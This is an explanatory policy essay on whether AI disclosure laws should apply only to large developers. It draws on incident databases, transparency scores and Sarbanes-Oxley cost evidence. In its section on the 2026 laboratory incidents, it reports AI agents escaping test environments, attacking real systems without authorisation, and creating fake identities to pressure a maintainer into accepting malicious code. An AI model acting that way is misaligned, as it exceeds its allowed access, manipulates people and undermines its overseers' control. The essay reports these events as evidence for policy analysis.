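# Size-Based Disclosure Duties for Large AI Developers

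## What a size-based disclosure duty is, and the argument for it

A size-based disclosure duty is a law that requires only organisations above a certain size to publish information or report it to an authority. Such duties have long existed in finance and employment law, and lawmakers now write them for AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and requires less of smaller ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is covered by the law, endorsed it, partly for "exempting smaller companies from unnecessary regulatory burdens".

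Disclosure is a modest thing to ask. A developer that publishes an honest account of careless practices has met a pure disclosure duty in full. A law that banned the practices, or made the developer obtain a licence first, would be a different kind of law. For a sense of what a disclosure duty can contain, take the proposal that Anthropic (2026) put to governments in June. Covered developers would publish a safety framework, a "system card" on the testing and capabilities of each major new model, and a risk report at least every six months. They would also report serious incidents to a government agency within 15 days of discovery. (The proposal goes on to outside evaluation and security requirements, which are more than disclosure.)

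Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on AI rules early in the debate, noted that publishing this information makes developers more accountable but can also reveal valuable designs or weaken security. They suggested starting with confidential reports to a regulator, which could then decide what to release.

### How a law measures size

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity. The trigger is the full legal test for who is covered, and it may combine several thresholds. For example, Anthropic's June proposal would cover a developer only if its models take more than 10^25 operations to train and it either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion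 a year on AI research and development.

Five quantities turn up again and again:

- **Revenue.** US businesses with under $500,000 in annual gross revenue fall below the enterprise threshold of the Fair Labor Standards Act and escape its record-keeping obligations.
- **Staff.** US workplace safety rules partly exempt businesses with at most 10 employees from keeping injury logs.
- **Users.** The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
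- **Spending.** Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, offer $1 billion a year on AI research and development as an illustrative line.
- **Training compute.** SB 53 starts from models that take more than 10^26 operations to train.

Each of these measures is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for something lawmakers care about but can't easily measure. Headcount stands in for the capacity to handle paperwork, user count for the number of people a failure would reach, and revenue, roughly, for both reach and ability to pay. Bommasani and colleagues advise choosing the proxy by the purpose of the rule. Revenue or headcount is adequate if the aim is to spare start-ups, but test results are more relevant if the aim is to catch models that could help with cyberattacks. Timing also limits the choice, since a developer can estimate compute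 before training begins but cannot count users until after release.

Training compute is a property of a model, not of the company that develops it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines it as the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, a measure of chip speed. One Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so training a model with 10^26 FLOP in a week would take roughly half a million such chips.

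That figure would be the same for a large company as for a new laboratory with one generous investor. Compute indicates a firm's size only because the firm has to pay for it. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26 run costs about $70 million and for a 10^25 run about $7 million, at optimistic 2024 rental prices, and they consider it an advantage that a compute threshold therefore spares small actors. But the number of operations per dollar on machine-learning chips has been doubling about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost under $9 million in a little over six years, and many more firms could afford it.

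Compute is also only loosely related to risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk. Because each of these links is loose, Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk and would use it only as an initial filter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the compute used in pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong. Some risks also come from a firm's conduct rather than its model, and measuring training compute would not reveal them. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the examples of a firm that lets a foreign state steal a powerful algorithmic secret and one that fails to vet new staff and suffers sabotage.

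### The argument and its two premises

The case for tying disclosure to size runs as follows.

1. *The harm premise.* Larger developers cause more expected harm than smaller ones, where expected harm means the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity.
2. *The cost premise.* Disclosure has a large fixed cost, and a fixed cost weighs less on a larger firm.
3. *Conclusion.* Disclosure duties should therefore rise with size, and below some size they should lapse.

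The harm premise seems plausible. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine one AI system used by hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies. An attack on it could make systems malfunction across the economy, even if the model could not cause a catastrophe by itself.

In other industries, it is less settled whether large or small firms do more harm. The law professor Bradford recounts in *Does Size Matter?* (2004) that Richard Pierce held small businesses responsible for a disproportionate share of the wrongs that regulation targets, whereas Ralph Nader and other populists blamed big business. Exemptions make the evidence harder to interpret, as Kaplow points out in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2017), because small firms may do disproportionate harm as a result of being exempt, with harmful activity moving to them. Fines and lawsuits also deter small firms less, since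 a firm with few assets cannot pay a large judgment.

But Pierce's view and the harm premise can both be true, because Pierce was talking about harm per unit of size. A firm a thousand times larger than another can do less harm per dollar of revenue and still do far more harm in total. Judging AI developers' own record requires the incident data.

Bradford's account of paperwork convincingly supports the cost premise. A firm has to find out what the rule requires, design a form, train the staff and check that they comply, and this takes about as long for five new hires as for five hundred. A company selling securities does much of the same legal and accounting work for a $1 million offering as for a $100 million one. Large firms can also employ a specialist for work that a small firm's owner does at night. Measured costs don't fit this theory as neatly. Research published by the Cato Institute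 (2024) finds an inverted-U relation between firm size and compliance costs in the United States, which would leave mid-sized firms worst off.

Figures for AI start-ups are scarce. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), which argues for adjusting disclosure to size, cites research in which a 200% rise in compliance costs takes a start-up's operating margin from 13% to −7%. If nothing else changes, tripling compliance costs removes 20 points of margin only if those costs already equal a tenth of revenue. The figure therefore describes a heavily regulated start-up and is poor evidence of what a safety report would cost a software company.

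How far the cost premise holds also depends on what the law requires developers to disclose. Bommasani and colleagues observe that companies already produce much of the relevant information for internal use, so sharing it is cheap. That is true of a large laboratory with its own testing team, but a small developer that has never tested for, say, help with biological weapons must pay for the tests before it has anything to report. With incident reporting, being able to notice an incident has some fixed cost, but the reporting cost arises only when something goes wrong. The case for exempting small firms from incident reporting is therefore much weaker than the case for exempting them from producing a long safety framework.

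### Two versions: efficiency and fairness

People who make this argument often conflate two ideas. The efficiency argument is that a duty should apply wherever its benefit exceeds its cost, and size matters because it affects that balance. The fairness argument is that those who profit most from AI and can best afford the paperwork should be accountable for more. Caputo (2025) describes compute-based rules as keeping burdens "on big companies that can best bear them", which could express either argument.

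Fairness and efficiency can support different conclusions in hard cases. If a rich developer's extra report would prevent nothing, fairness might still favour requiring it, but efficiency would not. If a poor developer's report would prevent a great deal of harm, efficiency favours requiring it, while the developer's limited ability to pay counts against doing so. Fairness to the public also favours requiring it, since a person hurt by a model has no reason to care about its maker's revenue.

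Anthropic, which has an interest in the outcome, suggested example thresholds in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. It said the purpose was to avoid burdening start-ups and "small developers with models at low risk". The quoted phrase leaves out small developers whose models are not low risk, and the rest of this section is mostly about them.

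### A simple model of the efficiency version

Bradford supplies the skeleton. Let *s* be the size of a firm, here its annual revenue. The duty costs *F* + *c·s* a year, where *F* is the fixed cost and *c* is the extra cost per dollar of revenue. Let *B(s)* be the harm that the duty can be expected to prevent in a year. The law should impose the duty where

B(s) > F + c·s

*B* measures the harm that disclosure prevents, which the harm premise doesn't establish because it is only about the harm a developer causes. A developer could be extremely dangerous and its disclosures still useless, because nobody reads them or can act on them. So supporters of disclosure must also claim that published information changes what developers, customers or governments do.

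The numbers in this example are invented. The fixed cost is $2 million and the variable cost is 0.1% of revenue. We first assume that the benefit grows in proportion to size, *B(s)* = *b·s*, with *b* at 0.9% of revenue.

| Annual revenue | Fixed cost | Fixed cost as share of revenue | Total cost | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2 million | 10% | $2.02 million | $0.18 million | −$1.84 million |
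| $250 million | $2 million | 0.8% | $2.25 million | $2.25 million | 0 |
| $10 billion | $2 million | 0.02% | $12 million | $90 million | +$78 million |

The duty breaks even at the firm size *s* where its benefit equals its cost: *b·s* = *F* + *c·s*, so *s* = *F*/(*b* − *c*). With *F* = $2 million and *b* − *c* = 0.008, that size is $250 million. Smaller firms should be exempt, because the cost of covering them exceeds the benefit.

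If *b* falls from 0.9% to 0.2%, the break-even size rises to $2 billion. Nobody has a good measurement of *b* for AI disclosure, so any revenue figure in a statute is a judgement about *b*, whether or not its drafters thought of it that way.

Bradford shows that some exemption is still better than none if harm per dollar varies with firm size, whether it is higher among small firms, as Pierce thought, or among large ones, as Nader did. Adding a lighter duty for medium-sized firms does not change this result, because the lighter duty has a fixed cost of its own. But an exemption also costs money to run, since regulators have to police who is exempt and firms have to work out whether they are. When Bradford includes these costs, the best cut-off falls, sometimes to zero.

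The formula above takes each firm's size as given, so doubling the fixed cost doubles the break-even size. Kaplow instead lets firms shrink to escape regulation. A firm that is indifferent between shrinking and complying would save exactly as much in compliance costs as it would lose in profit, so for that firm only the change in harm is left to weigh. Higher compliance costs therefore need not favour a higher exemption, and in some cases the best exemption is zero.

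### When the harm does not depend on size

Bradford's result depends on the assumption that the benefit line starts at zero, meaning that regulating a firm of size zero would prevent no harm. This is obviously right for a minimum wage, since an employer with no employees cannot underpay anyone. It is doubtful for AI, because a laboratory with no revenue can still hold a model that would help someone attack a power grid.

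Suppose instead that the benefit is a fixed amount *H*, whatever the firm's size. If a misused model would do $5 billion of damage, and disclosure lowers the yearly chance of that by 1 in 2,000, then *H* is $2.5 million. The $20 million firm's duty costs $2.02 million, so it passes the test, even though the cost is about a tenth of the firm's revenue. Because costs still rise with size and the benefit no longer does, the formula now exempts large firms instead of small ones, starting at revenue above $500 million.

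That last result is a poor basis for policy, because large developers surely add risks that grow with their reach. A more realistic benefit includes both a fixed part and a part that grows with size, *H* + *b·s*, which makes the break-even size (*F* − *H*)/(*b* − *c*). With the original numbers and an *H* of $1 million, the break-even size falls from $250 million to $125 million. Once *H* reaches $2 million, the full fixed cost, the break-even size is zero and no firm is small enough to exempt.

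Bradford argues that a small firm should not be exempt merely because it cannot afford to comply and might close. The cost in the formula should be that of the firm's cheapest response, and closing is one possible response. If the harm prevented exceeds even the value lost by closing, the duty should apply and the firm should close. Gentler remedies, which address the cost without giving up the information, should be tried first. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that governments make reporting cheaper with a well-designed interface and fewer duplicate demands, and a subsidy would do more. *Position* (2026), which defends energy reporting for open-source AI against the charge that it crushes small players, recommends phasing in requirements gradually.

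Ability to pay alone, then, can justify exempting a small firm only if its model is not dangerous, and it is hard to tell which firms those are. Suppose a hundred firms have $20 million in revenue each, and only one has the model in the example. Covering all hundred costs $202 million a year and prevents $2.5 million of expected harm, so the cost far exceeds the benefit. Covering only the firm with the dangerous model prevents the same harm for less than $2.5 million. Whether small developers should be exempt as a class therefore depends on whether a law can identify the exceptions at low cost, by compute, test results or some other sign.

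Two objections apply to every law based on this argument. The first is that firms may deliberately stay just under the threshold, much as bank customers in Toner and Fist's example split large transactions to avoid a $10,000 reporting threshold. The second is that a threshold based on company size misses small developers with powerful models. Bommasani and colleagues give the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

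## What incident and transparency records show about large developers

Nobody has figures for the probability and severity of harm from each developer's models, so the harm premise can't be tested properly. The closest substitutes are public collections of AI incidents, which researchers compile mostly from news reports. These collections give some evidence about everyday harm, such as fraud and invented legal citations. A series of incidents in 2026 involving the largest laboratories' own models gives better evidence about catastrophic risk.

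### How the trackers collect and code cases

The human editors who run the AI Incident Database (AIID) take reports from the public and experts, and group those about the same event under one numbered incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives a total of over 750 incidents. By the end of July 2026, the numbering had reached 1,618, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). The editors record separately who developed the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. Their guide defines a developer broadly, as whoever "built, trained, supplied, or materially produced" the technology.

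The totals partly reflect what the editors looked for. At least 15 of the 148 incidents they added between May and July 2026 come from Kosovo, because Atherton noticed some election deepfakes there and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country or involves a company.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, automates the work. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. Language models then pick out incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. They also write the summaries and label the type and severity of the harm. By early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,565 entries, over ten times as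 many as AIID. But it counts warnings as hazards. One entry for December 2 is about Elon Musk saying that AI could lead to human extinction. Entries are labeled by industry and type of harm but not by developer, so the labels can't be used to rank firms.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify AIID's reports by cause, type of risk and severity. It collects no cases of its own, so it omits any incident missing from AIID. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the tracker's current total as 1,600 incidents.

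The tracker's severity ratings need particular care because two experts reading the same reports often disagreed about how severe the harm was. For the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), they separately rated the same 10 incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the experts' eventual consensus at least that well, but 0.31 is a low level of agreement. The disagreement matters for the harm premise, which is partly a claim about severity.

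### Counts by developer

The published rankings of developers are old or hard to interpret. An undated page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 14% of incidents to OpenAI and 10% to Meta, with the developer unknown in almost half. Those two percentages are shares of only the incidents involving the ten most frequently reported developers, so the firms' shares of all incidents must be lower.

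In December 2024 Surfshark, a company that sells VPN software, counted incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) by company and found 48 for Facebook, 40 for Tesla, 39 for OpenAI, 33 for Google and 24 for Amazon. It said these five companies accounted for over 35% of incidents. However, the five figures add up to 184, and AIID already held more than 750 incidents, so the share was at most about a quarter. Some of these incidents also don't involve the kind of model that AI disclosure laws cover. Tesla is included mainly as a carmaker, and one of the Facebook cases is about an algorithm that allegedly showed job advertisements in a biased way.

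A quarter of all recorded incidents is still a lot for five companies. But the AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on press coverage, and famous firms attract more of it, so this share is weaker evidence for the harm premise than it would be if AIID sampled incidents evenly. On AIID's *OpenAI* page, 46 reports support the entry on a shooting at Florida State University, whose accused gunman allegedly discussed attacks with ChatGPT beforehand. OpenAI denies responsibility. Only one report supports the entry on Latitude, a small games company whose players manipulated its game, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 model, into producing sexual material involving children. The shooting killed two people, so it is not surprising that it drew more coverage, but if one reporter had passed over the Latitude story, it might not be in the database. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which examined 962 AIID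 incidents, found the statistics "heavily impacted by sampling bias" and relied on comparing similar cases instead.

Another difficulty is that the developer is often not the deployer. AIID also links the Latitude incident to OpenAI. A company that supplies models to thousands of others will accumulate incidents this way from products it doesn't run. In *Mata v. Avianca*, OpenAI had developed ChatGPT, which invented court cases, but a lawyer cited them in court. OpenAI is even listed as a harmed party in one case, in which a criminal network used stolen credentials to get around safety controls and make fake sexual images of celebrities.

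The counts also don't adjust for how many people use each product. Calculating rates requires user numbers, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that no company published detailed usage statistics for its flagship model. The example below therefore uses OpenAI's incident count from Surfshark and assumed values for everything else.

| | OpenAI | Imaginary small developer |
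|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents to date | 39 | 1 (assumed) |
| Users | 300 million (assumed) | 100,000 (assumed) |
| Incidents per million users | 0.13 | 10 |

On these numbers, the small developer's rate is about 77 times OpenAI's, while OpenAI's total is 39 times the small developer's. The total matters more for a disclosure duty, because much of the duty's cost is fixed. But press attention distorts the total more than the rate. If AIID records half of OpenAI's incidents but only one in fifty of the small developer's, the true totals would be 78 and 50, and OpenAI's would be only about 1.6 times the small developer's.

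### Everyday harm from small and unknown makers

About half of the incidents in the MIT data are intentional, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Malicious use is the largest category, and the vast majority of it is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake video. Some of the tools are obscure, such as 007TG, a platform on Atherton's list that was reportedly used by scam networks with links to $75 million in proceeds.

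Apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes are the clearest problem for the harm premise. A few people can run such an app, and it can do serious damage in a single school. Twelve of the 148 incidents in Atherton's roundup involve sexual images or abuse of this general kind, including cases at schools in Texas, Illinois and Tasmania. At least six of the twelve titles name no developer. The victims and the local police may never learn which app a classmate used, so these cases aren't counted against any developer.

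Large developers cause this harm as well. At least two of the twelve titles name Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The AI Incident Database's *xAI* page has an entry, based on 29 reports, on Grok generating sexualised images of adults and minors without consent and posting them in replies on the social network X. A small app maker could hardly have reached so many people so quickly. TIME reported that, after an uproar, xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. New Mexico sued the company in December 2026, alleging that it had ignored repeated warnings.

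A large developer probably causes more everyday harm than a small one, even if it is more careful, because having hundreds of millions of users rather than a few thousand creates far more opportunities for harm. But the records don't show that large developers as a group cause most everyday harm. Many cases have no known developer, so smaller developers could together account for most of it.

Size-based disclosure rules can reasonably exempt small firms that make fake-nude apps, as long as other laws cover what those firms do. A safety report from such a firm would prevent very little harm, because the harm is the product's purpose, which the firm already advertises. A ban on the product or an order to take the images down would address the harm directly.

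### The 2026 incidents at the largest laboratories

Only 2% of the incidents in the MIT data occurred before the AI system was deployed. The databases are therefore a poor guide to what happens while a laboratory is still training or testing a model, which is when several of the most worrying events of 2026 occurred.

In July, OpenAI reported that models in an internal test of hacking ability had escaped their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the activity. Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute found something similar in its own testing. It had run a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions,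 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*.

Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that AI agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Neither of the two companies whose models were involved sells its model in the configuration that the institute tested. The institute later stated in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm had resulted.

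Anthropic disclosed four other incidents, all in evaluations built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

OpenAI paused some of its work twice. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It had found that an upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to a statement that Constellation Research quotes. Anthropic said its own models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).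 In a second, broader pause from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, as it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

These events provide support for the harm premise that the incident counts cannot. The models that attacked real targets came from two of the world's best-funded developers, and one of the models was still in internal use or testing when its developer judged the risk potentially critical. An accident with such a model could be far worse than any incident recorded in AIID.

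But the evidence is skewed toward the leading laboratories, because governments and outside testers concentrate on them. Looking for incidents is also expensive, so a small laboratory could have the same accident and never find out. To check for further cases, Anthropic scanned its records of model activity and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The tests also ran under unusual conditions. For example, the models in the four Anthropic incidents lacked the cyber safeguards that the company puts on its released products.

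The incidents were dangerous because the models were capable, and a small firm with the same models would pose much the same risk. Building the most capable models currently takes a great deal of money, so the largest developers pose more catastrophic risk than most small ones. The premise that larger developers pose more risk is therefore stronger for catastrophic harm than for everyday harm, but only while size remains a good proxy for capability. Small developers with dangerous low-compute models are an exception.

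### What developers disclose without being made to

A legal duty to disclose would add little if large developers already published everything useful. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic check on whether they do. Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, also helps lead the index. The latest edition, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

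Each indicator is worth one point, so the overall score gives equal weight to water use and biological risk. The last column of this table therefore covers only the ten indicators on risks and on the measures developers build into a model to reduce them.

| Company | Overall score, out of 100 | Risk and mitigation indicators met, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | 72 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 6 |
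| Anthropic | 46 | 7 |
| Google | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | 39 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | 1 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 |

OpenAI and Anthropic do much better on safety than their overall scores suggest. They score lower overall because they disclose almost nothing about data and computing power. Google, Meta and xAI are also very large, but Google meets only three of the ten safety indicators, Meta meets one and xAI meets none. Of the 13 companies, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their model for risks before release and published the results at release.

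Company size explains little of the differences in transparency scores. Wan and colleagues report an average of 46.4 for established technology firms and 35.6 for start-ups, but their final scores give averages of 41.0 and 40.4 when xAI is counted as an established firm, as they classify it. The established firms' average is that high only because of IBM, and the group labeled "start-ups" includes OpenAI and Anthropic. The type of customer is a much better predictor. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses average 68, against 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risk and so demand more information about it. IBM may also have less to hide from competitors, since it puts the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at only $10 million. Companies disclose the least about computing power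 for the models that used the most of it, according to outside estimates.

The index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The researchers changed the test in 2025, so the latest fall does not necessarily mean that developers became less open. Fifty-five of the 2025 indicators are new and nine are unchanged, and the team made several indicators stricter. Stanford HAI, one of the institutes behind the index, notes this change when it reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31.

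Falling participation is a clearer sign that companies are becoming less willing to disclose. In 2024, 74% of the companies contacted agreed to prepare reports on themselves, but only 30% did in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped preparing them.

The 2025 scores are a fair test of voluntary disclosure because the companies chose their flagship models in May 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Later reports are a less clean test because the law now requires some of what they contain. On this evidence, a disclosure duty would change little for developers that already publish their risk tests, but it would change a lot for developers like xAI or Meta.

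A disclosure duty would also stop companies from withdrawing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but by 2025 it no longer did. A duty limited to the largest developers would not have prevented this, because the model took 6 × 10^23 operations to train, less than a hundredth of SB 53's threshold of 10^26.

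## United States securities law: what disclosure costs, and who avoids it

AI disclosure laws are too new for anyone to have measured what they cost or how many developers avoid them. United States securities law provides much better evidence. It has required less of smaller listed companies for decades, and every listed company publishes its accounts, so economists can compare companies just above and below a size threshold.

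### The rule and its exemptions

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 concerns internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate, such as making a second person approve large payments. Section 404(a) requires the managers of every public company to assess those controls each year and publish the result. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to test the controls as well and publish an opinion on them. This second duty goes beyond disclosure, as does the outside evaluation in Anthropic's proposal for AI developers.

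Only larger companies need the auditor's report. The main measure of size is *public float*, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, repeatedly postponed the duty for companies with a float under $75 million, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. The JOBS Act of 2012 then gave an exemption of up to five years to "emerging growth companies", which are newly listed firms with revenue below a ceiling. In 2020 the SEC added an exemption for companies with a larger float but little revenue, such as biotechnology firms that spend years developing a drug before they sell anything.

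This table shows the resulting rules as set out in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (June 2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

| Public float | Annual revenue | Auditor's report required? |
|---|---|---|
| Under $75 million | Any | No |
| $75 million to under $700 million | Under $100 million | No |
| $75 million to under $700 million | $100 million or more | Yes, unless an emerging growth company |
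| $700 million or more | Any | Yes |
| Emerging growth company | Under $1.235 billion | No, for up to five years |

An emerging growth company loses its status early if its float passes $700 million.

In May 2026, the SEC proposed exempting far more companies from the auditor's report. Its proposed rule, *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), would sort companies into two main categories and require the report only from the upper one, which would be limited to companies with a float of at least $2 billion. The SEC estimates that 26.7% of registered companies would be newly exempt, according to *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*, a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn.

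Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami who opposes the proposal in its current form, estimates that it would exempt about 1,600 companies, or 58% of those that now obtain the auditor's report. Some of them are very large. GE Vernova, which General Electric recently spun off, has a float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees, and it already obtains the report. The proposal would treat it as a new company and exempt it, because a company would need 60 months of public reporting to enter the upper category and GE Vernova hasn't reached that.

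### What compliance costs companies of different sizes

Early figures fit well with the premise that disclosure costs weigh more heavily on small companies. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reported GAO's finding that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, nearly nine times the 13 cents paid by companies worth over $1 billion. However, these fees covered the whole audit, most of which a company would need even without Sarbanes-Oxley.

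GAO cites a survey by the consulting firm Protiviti of what companies spend on the work they do themselves. Companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million a year, and those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. On these averages, a company with $1 billion in revenue spends roughly 0.1% of its revenue on this work, and a company with $20 billion spends about 0.009%.

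*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) uses the SEC's survey of companies to estimate that the cost of complying with section 404 rises with float to the power of 0.456. A power of 0 would mean a fixed cost, and a power of 1 would mean a cost proportional to size. At 0.456, a company with ten times the float pays about 2.9 times as much, so its cost per dollar of float is 71% lower. The cost premise holds here, but the cost still rises with size because large companies have more offices, systems and controls to test.

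The best-known estimate of how much the rule added to audit fees comes from Iliev (2010), *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, which used the delay for small companies. A company with a float of $80 million had to comply and one with $70 million did not, but the two are otherwise much alike, so the rule probably caused any jump in audit fees at the threshold. Foreign companies provided a second comparison, since those with a float under $700 million could put off the auditor's report. According to Ewens and colleagues, Iliev found that section 404 raised audit fees by 98%. They apply this to a typical earlier fee of $135,000 for companies near the threshold, which gives an extra $132,000 a year.

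More recent increases are much smaller. GAO followed 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022, and found that their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay for a trial run. The 13% is not fully comparable with Iliev's 98%, because his small companies had put off all of section 404, whereas GAO's were already doing the managers' assessment. The auditors' regulator also cut the required procedures in 2007. Even so, a rule's cost in its first years seems to be a poor guide to its lasting cost.

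Companies often say the burden is growing. The chief executive of Arcutis, which develops treatments for skin diseases, told a House hearing that the company had spent $11 million on section 404(b) and that its auditor's fees had risen 24% in a year, according to Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*. But witnesses who want an exemption have a reason to choose striking figures, and GAO found no significant change in its sample's audit fees from 2019 to 2023.

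The burden of disclosure may depend on a company's age, not just its size. Allen (2025) testified to Congress that the auditor's report may reduce investment in innovation at young companies, whatever their size. If so, a temporary exemption for new companies, like the one in the JOBS Act, addresses the problem better than a permanent one for small companies.

The other finding, the inverted U mentioned earlier, comes from Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, which measured the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance tasks of every kind. That share was about 47% greater at firms with around 500 employees than at the smallest firms. This doesn't refute the fixed-cost argument, because the smallest firms are exempt from many rules. Their low spending may partly reflect those exemptions, so it is a poor guide to what compliance would cost them.

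### How companies stay under the line

Iliev's comparison works only if companies don't choose which side of the line they are on. But Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some companies deliberately kept their float below $75 million while the SEC kept postponing the rule. They also found that these companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares held by outsiders and released more bad news.

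If companies invest less to avoid a report, the exemption harms the economy in a way that compliance budgets don't record. Ewens and colleagues looked for this effect and didn't find it. They compared companies just below each threshold with companies just above it, in years when the threshold mattered and in years when it didn't. The companies below had more debt and paid more to shareholders, which means they had replaced shares with borrowing, but their investment, total assets and profitability were no different. The two studies have similar findings on payouts and bad news but different findings on investment, which matters most for judging the harm done by avoidance.

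Companies can also stay below the threshold through timing. The SEC measures float at the end of a company's second financial quarter, so a low share price on that date is enough. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* reports that companies near the threshold temporarily lowered their market value in that quarter, partly by understating earnings. Ewens and colleagues doubt the earnings claim, since most companies announce second-quarter earnings after the measurement date. But they do find that companies below the threshold released more bad news in the second quarter and not in the third.

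The SEC's 2026 proposal would average the share price over the last ten trading days of the quarter, according to *More Big News* (2026), a post on a website for corporate lawyers. This would make a one-day dip less useful but would do little about a price a company had held down for weeks.

### How bunching yields a cost estimate

Bunching means that unusually many companies are just below a threshold. It makes a simple comparison of companies on either side unreliable, but Ewens and colleagues use it to estimate what the rule costs. A company that takes on extra debt to avoid a rule must expect the rule to cost it more than the debt. If we can find the company for which the two costs are equal, and we know the cost of the debt, we know the cost of the rule.

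For the $75 million line, the method works like this.

1. *Plot the companies' floats while the rule applies.* Ewens and colleagues use 2003 to 2007, and only companies that were below the line the year before.
2. *Plot them for years without the rule.* Here these are 1994 to 2002. This second curve stands in for how large the companies would have been if they had had nothing to avoid.
3. *Measure the gap.* Both curves are cumulative: at each value of float, they give the number or share of companies at or below it. Bunching pushes the first curve above the second around the line, because some companies that would have been above $75 million are now below it.
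4. *Find the marginal company.* This is the largest company that would still bother to shrink. If *A* is the area between the curves and *f* is the density of companies near the line in normal years, the marginal company's natural float lies above the line by a distance of

Δ = √(2A / f)

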